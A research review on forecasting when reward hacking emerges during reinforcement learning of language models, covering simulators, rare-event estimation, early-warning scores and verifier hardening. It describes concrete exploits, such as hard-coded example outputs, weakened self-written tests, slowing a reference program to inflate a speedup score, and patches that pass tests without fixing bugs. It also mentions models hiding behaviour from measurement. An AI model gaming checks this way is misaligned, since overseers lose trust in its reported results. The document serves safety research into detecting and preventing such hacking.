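More rollouts per prompt can make hacking take over at an earlier step. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a larger sample being more likely to contain a rare exploit. Each step has 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raises the total from 256 to 1,024. At the 0.09% starting rate measured in other runs of Qwen3 4B with this loophole, exploit attempts would go from about one every four steps to about one per step.

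However, each hack has less effect in a larger group. If a hack is the only rewarded answer in a group of $G$, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, and the simulator averages the signal over all $G$ rollouts. A single hack then contributes 0.24 in a group of 16 and 0.12 in a group of 64. Four times as many hacks, each with half the effect, give about twice the push toward the exploit per step. An exploit could therefore take over in half as many steps and still need twice as many rollouts.

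On prompts where many other answers earn the reward, a hack's advantage hardly depends on group size, and the average update toward the hack stays about the same. This may explain why *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which tested three models and two group sizes, found that the average reward curve was nearly independent of group size. Average reward mostly reflects common behaviour, which even a small group samples well. Group size should matter most for rare exploits on hard prompts.

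SimHack handles a new learning rate by rescaling its updates. The slower recipe uses a rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, so the same total change takes about 2.3 times as many steps. Rescaling worked for this recipe, the only slower one in the main test, but rescaling alone would miss cases where the learning rate changes which answers training favors. Li and colleagues found such a case when they tried five rates with wrong answers that each worked on a single problem. At the three lowest rates, training reduced these answers' share of accepted answers in all ten runs, while at the two highest it increased their share in all ten.

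Some of Deng and colleagues' runs also used a starting-policy penalty ten times stronger than the default, but their published comparisons don't isolate its effect on onset.

Prompt order changes when hacking begins, even though the model sees the same problems. Starting with the easiest prompts is common practice, but it led to earlier hacking than many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts for late in training, when few correct answers compete with exploits. This explanation is consistent with the competition effects described earlier.

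They then designed further orders by hand to delay hacking and used SimHack to choose four for real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orders (random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last). Before onset, the models also wrote correct, hack-free code slightly more often (a 4.7% relative gain). Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

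The delay nearly doubles the usable length of a run. It is less clear how much of the delay is due to the simulator, because Deng and colleagues did not train models on the designs that SimHack rejected. Those designs also aimed to delay hacking and might have done nearly as well.

SimHack's links can also identify the prompts that spread hacking most. In the environment with visible examples, the top-ranked prompt asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the model's answer hard-codes the three example results and returns zero for everything else. Blatant shortcuts like this were at first much rarer than genuine but wrong attempts that happened to pass the examples, but they eventually dominated training. Removing the highest-ranked prompts and retraining would test whether they cause the spread.

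### Why exposure works within a run but not between recipes

Deng and colleagues find that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't guarantee an earlier onset. This is compatible with the success of exposure as a predictor, even though exposure is proportional to an exploit's initial rate, because Lyu and colleagues compare exploits within a run, while Deng and colleagues compare runs.

Suppose an exploit takes hold after $K$ rewarded responses that use it, and $x$ such responses occur per step. Its onset is then around step $K/x$. $K$ should be similar for all exploits in one run because they share the same learning rate, prompts, group size and competition from honest answers, but a different recipe can change it. As a hypothetical example, an exploit with $K = 300$ and $x = 2$ takes hold at step 150, while one in another recipe with $K = 900$ and $x = 4$ takes hold at step 225, even though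 it is rewarded twice as often per step.

Other experiments also show that a change of recipe can outweigh the starting rate. Lyu and colleagues' patterns succeeded on hard prompts at some exposures but failed on easy prompts at exposures several times higher. Deng and colleagues present their result as a correction to Prime Intellect, which had linked a planted word's starting frequency to its onset. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Prime Intellect also found that changing only how it scored the visible task could double the time to onset.

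The order in which exploits appear can change with the task. Wang and colleagues planted a preference for certain words in the judge, and the same model began exploiting it at step 116 on instruction-following tasks but at step 460 on medical questions. When the planted preference was for self-praise, exploitation began at step 478 on the instruction-following tasks and by step 91 on the medical questions. The starting rates probably also differed between the two sets of tasks, so this comparison does not test the recipe with propensity held fixed. Still, a ranking of exploits from one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

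Two training runs can start with the same policy and the same expected rewards but end with opposite behavior. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering that it follows always earned a fixed reward, even without a valid proof, so this answer was a bluff whenever the statement did not follow. The honest answer earned a larger reward, but only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow. In a control, the honest answer was rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate on such lists.

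In both versions, honesty initially earned 95% as much reward as bluffing on average. With real checking, all four runs first became less honest and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. With random rewards, all four collapsed into bluffing. Real checking rewarded the model for getting better at the lists, and in these runs the model improved while it was still making some honest attempts. Exposure is the same at the start of both versions, so it can't distinguish them. A forecaster also has to predict how quickly the honest alternative will improve, which SimHack attempts by tracking correct answers alongside hacks.

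Bottman and Oblomkov also changed the outcome by changing the order of training. With a somewhat lower reward for honest answers, a model trained on harder problems fell to between 4% and 15% honest and was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. When they first trained it with a higher reward for honest answers and then cut the reward to the same level, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

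Exposure and simulation could be combined. In these experiments, SimHack has only one hacking category, so it forecasts when hacking takes over but not which exploit takes over. Its equations allow any number of categories, so a version with one category per exploit could start from the measured propensities and forecast both. That version would need reference runs that contain each exploit.

### What the forecaster must already have

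SimHack learns a separate set of numbers for each prompt in the reference runs, so it can forecast the effect of reordering those prompts or selecting different ones from among them, but not the effect of adding new prompts. Deng and colleagues also fitted it separately for each loophole, so they did not test whether what it learns about one loophole helps forecast another.

The forecaster must also know the loophole and have a detector that labels every rollout. For `run_tests()`, the detector checks whether the model's test function accepts a trivial placeholder, rejects a known correct solution or is weaker than the real test suite. This works because each problem comes with a reliable solution and tests. Without these, the labels would contain errors, and the simulator would learn the dynamics of whatever the detector flags. A new variant of the exploit that the detector misses would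 count as a correct answer or an ordinary failure.

Rare exploits are hard to forecast even with a perfect detector. If every prompt had a hacking rate of 0.09%, about 40% of the prompts would show no hacks in 1,024 samples. SimHack replaces these measured rates of zero with a small positive number. For a much rarer exploit, nearly every prompt would show no hacks, and the forecast would depend heavily on that arbitrary number.

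SimHack's most restrictive requirement is that some reference runs must already contain hacking, because it learns how hacking spreads from those rollouts. Such runs can be hard to get, since none of Lyu and colleagues' patterns spread in the runs where they had not planted them. Using a small model for the reference runs saves money, but the small model may be unable to carry out an exploit that a larger one can, and SimHack would then have no examples of that exploit.

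## Estimating exploits too rare to sample, and ones nobody has listed

Exposure is useful only for exploits that turn up when a forecaster samples the starting policy. If an exploit appears in none of $n$ answers, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that a run of 76,800 rollouts has less than a 5% chance of producing an exploit, a developer would have to show that the exploit's rate is below about one in 1.5 million. That takes about 4.5 million answers without the exploit, nearly 60 times as many as the run itself would generate.

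### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second distribution, the *proposal*, which produces the exploit more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the policy and $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal. Let $E(y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. The exploit's probability is

$$P = \sum_y \pi(y)E(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,E(y).$$

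The second sum is an average over answers from the proposal, so a forecaster can draw $m$ of them and compute

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,E(y_i).$$

If the policy writes an exploit once in a million answers and the proposal writes it half the time, each hit counts as two millionths, and a hundred answers from the proposal give a good estimate. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every exploit the policy can produce.

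An importance sampling estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the policy reaches an exploit deliberately in one answer in ten million and by accident in nine in ten million. The proposal is a model trained to cheat, which reaches the exploit deliberately in half its answers and by accident in one in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal contains about 500 deliberate exploits and almost certainly no accidental ones. The estimate is then about one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate, and repeated samples would usually agree closely. About one such sample in 1,000 includes an accidental exploit, which has a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 900 times the true rate. The method is right on average only because of these rare overestimates.

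Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an accurate estimate needs roughly $e^{D}$ samples. For a rare event, $D$ is the KL divergence between the policy's own distribution of exploits and the proposal. In the example, this comes to about 190,000 samples, which is too low because the accidental exploit turns up only once in a million samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the full theorem also depends on how much the log weights vary, and here one weight is 4.5 million times the other.

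Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with other methods on models with one to four layers. They estimated how often random inputs make a model output a particular token, for rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs to find the true rates. Importance sampling did best overall, but they warn that it will probably fail if the search can't find any input that triggers the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the search often finds no such input for the rarest targets, and the estimate is then zero.

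Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into more common steps. They score how close the model is to producing the target, estimate how often samples reach a low score, then how often those samples reach a higher one, and so on up to the target, and multiply the results. Six steps that each have a one in ten chance give a probability of one in a million, and estimating each step takes only a modest sample. This works for a single output token because the model's internal numbers provide a score, but a whole program that fools a verifier has no obvious equivalent score.

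### A test on coding exploits

EleutherAI tried importance sampling on whole programs, using 1,200 coding problems whose verifiers are each open to one of its 26 kinds of exploit. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 kinds and studied how often the model used ten of the others as training went on. To get a proposal, it used a method it calls *reasoning interpolation*:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on exploits without any written reasoning.
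2. Have the donor solve problems with reasoning.
3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the original model and let it finish the answer.
4. Weight each successful exploit by how likely the original model was to write those opening words, relative to the donor.

Training on exploits alone doesn't directly change how the donor reasons, so its openings should still be probable under the original model. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor were typically several hundred thousand times as probable as openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the same purpose. The donor's openings also led to exploits in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet's.

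The estimates were still far too low early in training. EleutherAI compared them with rates from ordinary sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the true rate rose. These early estimates typically depended on one to ten successful exploits each. The impossible value of 140% has a similar cause, since a few answers with very large weights can dominate the average.

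EleutherAI traces the early underestimates to accidental exploits, as in the example with two routes. The donor's openings steer the model towards cheating from the first words, whereas most early exploits came from benign reasoning. Even at checkpoint 44, the first exploit-related word typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. The method did better on four kinds of exploit that were more complicated and that ordinary sampling first detected at checkpoint 25, with an estimate of 0.081% against a measured 0.099%. But the estimates for the other kinds also came closer to the measured rates at about that point, so the method may not really work better on the more complicated kinds.

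The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would end up in more than 10% of answers. The table gives the AUROC for each method:

| Source of the score | First two checkpoints | First three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the model's own donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a donor in another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
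| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The perfect score covers 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it didn't. Eight of those ten come from a control model trained on ordinary data, so most of the comparisons only test whether the method can recognise a model trained on exploits. In a real run, the exploits that emerge and those that don't would come from the same training data. Within the exploit-trained model, the method ranked the six kinds of exploit that emerged above the two that didn't, which a random ordering would do one time in 28. EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy and that the experiment used fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning.

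### Extrapolating from the most exploitable prompts

An exploit can be much more likely on some prompts than on others, so a small test may miss the prompts where it is most likely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how likely a behaviour will be on the worst prompt in a much larger set. For each prompt in a small set, they measure the probability $p$ that the model shows the behaviour and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share $S$ of prompts scoring above a high value $\psi$ follows

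$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, and converting back gives its probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

Suppose that in a test on 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an exploit probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between these points, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the line gives the same proportional fall for every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. With 16 rollouts each time it came up in training, that last prompt would have a 24% chance of producing the exploit at least once.

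Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, and in a related test they forecast the total risk over up to 500,000. The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. For the dangerous information, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

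Applying this to exploits requires a way to measure very small probabilities on individual prompts. If the exploit is one fixed text, a single pass through the model gives its probability. If the model can write the exploit in many ways, estimating its probability would require sampling, and the exploit may be too rare to show up in the samples. The probability of example exploits can also be a poor guide. In EleutherAI's results, it predicted which kinds would emerge no better than chance. The method also assumes that the test and training prompts come from the same source and that the model stays the same, so it could help to forecast when an exploit first appears, but not how it spreads afterwards.

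A policy that deliberately avoided a behaviour while someone was measuring it would spoil any estimate based on its samples.

### Warnings once training has begun

Jones and colleagues' method could be applied to a starting policy before training. EleutherAI's slopes, like the odds ratio that Wang and colleagues computed over 60 training steps, require checkpoints from the run itself. Both measures can reflect what the model has learned so far, but they provide less advance warning.

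*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for warning signs of exploitation in what a model understands about its tests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on about 3,200 programming problems, using tests with three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programs, which all passed the flawed tests but failed the proper ones. They asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it exploited them. Two other models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

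They dated the onset of hacking to step 164, when at least a quarter of answers were hacks at two evaluations in a row. The warning score had passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. It also added information to the current hacking rate, as the table of hacking rates 20 steps later shows:

| Current hacking rate | Low warning score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
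| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that hardly hacked but had a high score was therefore heading for more hacking than one that already hacked in 15% to 30% of answers but had a low score. The table covers 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The researchers also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead needs testing on new runs.

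The model's ordinary reasoning did not reveal that it understood the exploit in about a third of the cases where its replies to direct questions did. Measurements of the model's internal activity detected each of the three kinds of understanding four to seven steps sooner than the questions did.

A high score does not always mean hacking will follow. The score stayed at about 0.73 in the branch where a correct reward nearly stopped the hacking. The score reflects the model's knowledge, but hacking also depends on whether the verifier still rewards it. Golechha and colleagues' models likewise had learned about exploits they almost never used. The questions also require examples of known exploits, so the method may miss new kinds.

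The study also gives evidence that early exploits in reinforcement learning can be accidental. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of the hacked programs as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the program failed the task.

### How much a sample has missed

The forecasts so far all require someone to have identified the exploit. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and *STADS* (2018) applies their statistics to software testing. The Good–Turing estimator gives the probability that the next test input will show a kind of behaviour not seen before:

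$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a forecaster samples 4,000 answers and sorts them by which lines of the verifier's code they cause to run. If six kinds appear exactly once, the next answer has about a 0.15% chance of being a new kind.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error, this figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next test will. The same reasoning could bound the rate of unlisted exploits without a detector for them, but only if each exploit counts as a new kind. An exploit that runs the same lines of code as an honest answer would not be counted, and a language-model judge has no comparable lines to sort by. The bound is also loose, since a rate of 0.15% would allow about 115 exploits in a run of 76,800 rollouts.

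### Testing the verifier with generated answers

Developers can also search for exploits by testing the verifier directly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers from templates and ran them through pairs of verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter. An answer that only the buggy verifier accepts is a candidate exploit. One buggy verifier, for example, took the first number in a response as the final answer. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none.

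These rates are weak evidence about ordinary verifiers, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote templates to trigger them. The tests on existing software are more informative. A widely available mathematics checker, math-verify, accepted all ten answers that mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the designer wants. Another program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read their format. A low acceptance rate can therefore mean that the test never reached the part of the verifier it was meant to check.

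Comparing two verifiers can't reveal a flaw that both share, and fixed templates cover only the mistakes their designer thought of. Ray also didn't test a trained language model, so the method measures whether verifiers accept an exploit, not how likely a model is to produce it.

### Asking a stronger model to find exploits

A capable model can find exploits that no template covers. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models, which could not see the verifiers, to pass 1,968 computer tasks without solving them, and found exploits in 16%. Another task rewarded fast programs, scoring each one by dividing a reference program's running time by its own. A model that could read the verifier noticed this and slowed down the reference program, getting a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

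None of 49 attempts without access to the verifier found this exploit, so its rate is probably below about 6%. But a training run makes many thousands of attempts and could find the exploit even if its rate is much lower than that. It therefore makes sense to let the searching model read the verifier, even if the policy in training will never see it.

The number of exploits found depends heavily on the model that searches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked two models to write patches that pass the tests for 49 real software bugs without properly fixing them. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 in three runs. Both models saw part of the official fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's average fell from 58% of tasks to 32%, and 31% of the patches that passed the tests were the official fix. Counting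 every passing patch as an exploit would therefore have greatly overstated the number of exploits.

Rajan's repeated runs show how the Good–Turing estimate can be falsely reassuring. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 35 different tasks across the three runs, six of them in only one run. The estimate is that about 7% of the successes in a fourth run, or about two, would be on new tasks. This suggests that Sonnet 5.5 has few exploits left to find, but a stronger model could still find many more, as Sonnet 5.5 did after Sonnet 4.

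A model looking for shortcuts can also miss simple gaps in a verifier. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways and submitted them to the real checkers. Five checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it gave full marks even when the requested locations were missing. A model told to look for exploits had earlier finished four of these five tasks and failed all four.

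Past incidents can guide a search for exploits, but the search may then miss flaws unlike them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a system that found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, using eight categories drawn from earlier incidents. A model told to cheat may also miss exploits that arise from poor work rather than deliberate cheating. Two of the ten kinds of exploit that EleutherAI tested often arose this way, including one in which the verifier passes programs that run too slowly.

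Developers can use the exploits they find to repair the verifier and then search again. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model for repeated rounds of attack and repair on 102 tasks. Afterwards, the stronger Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 12% of its attacks, down from 70%, but in 63% when it could read the repaired verifier. The repairs therefore made exploits harder to find but left many in place.

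Some exploits may become visible only during training. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tasks for AI agents, tested its verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. In reinforcement learning experiments with an early version of the verifier, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model that judged them. Small changes to correct actions would be unlikely to produce such code. Its growing complexity suggests that training built up the exploit gradually, in which case the starting policy may never have produced the finished version.
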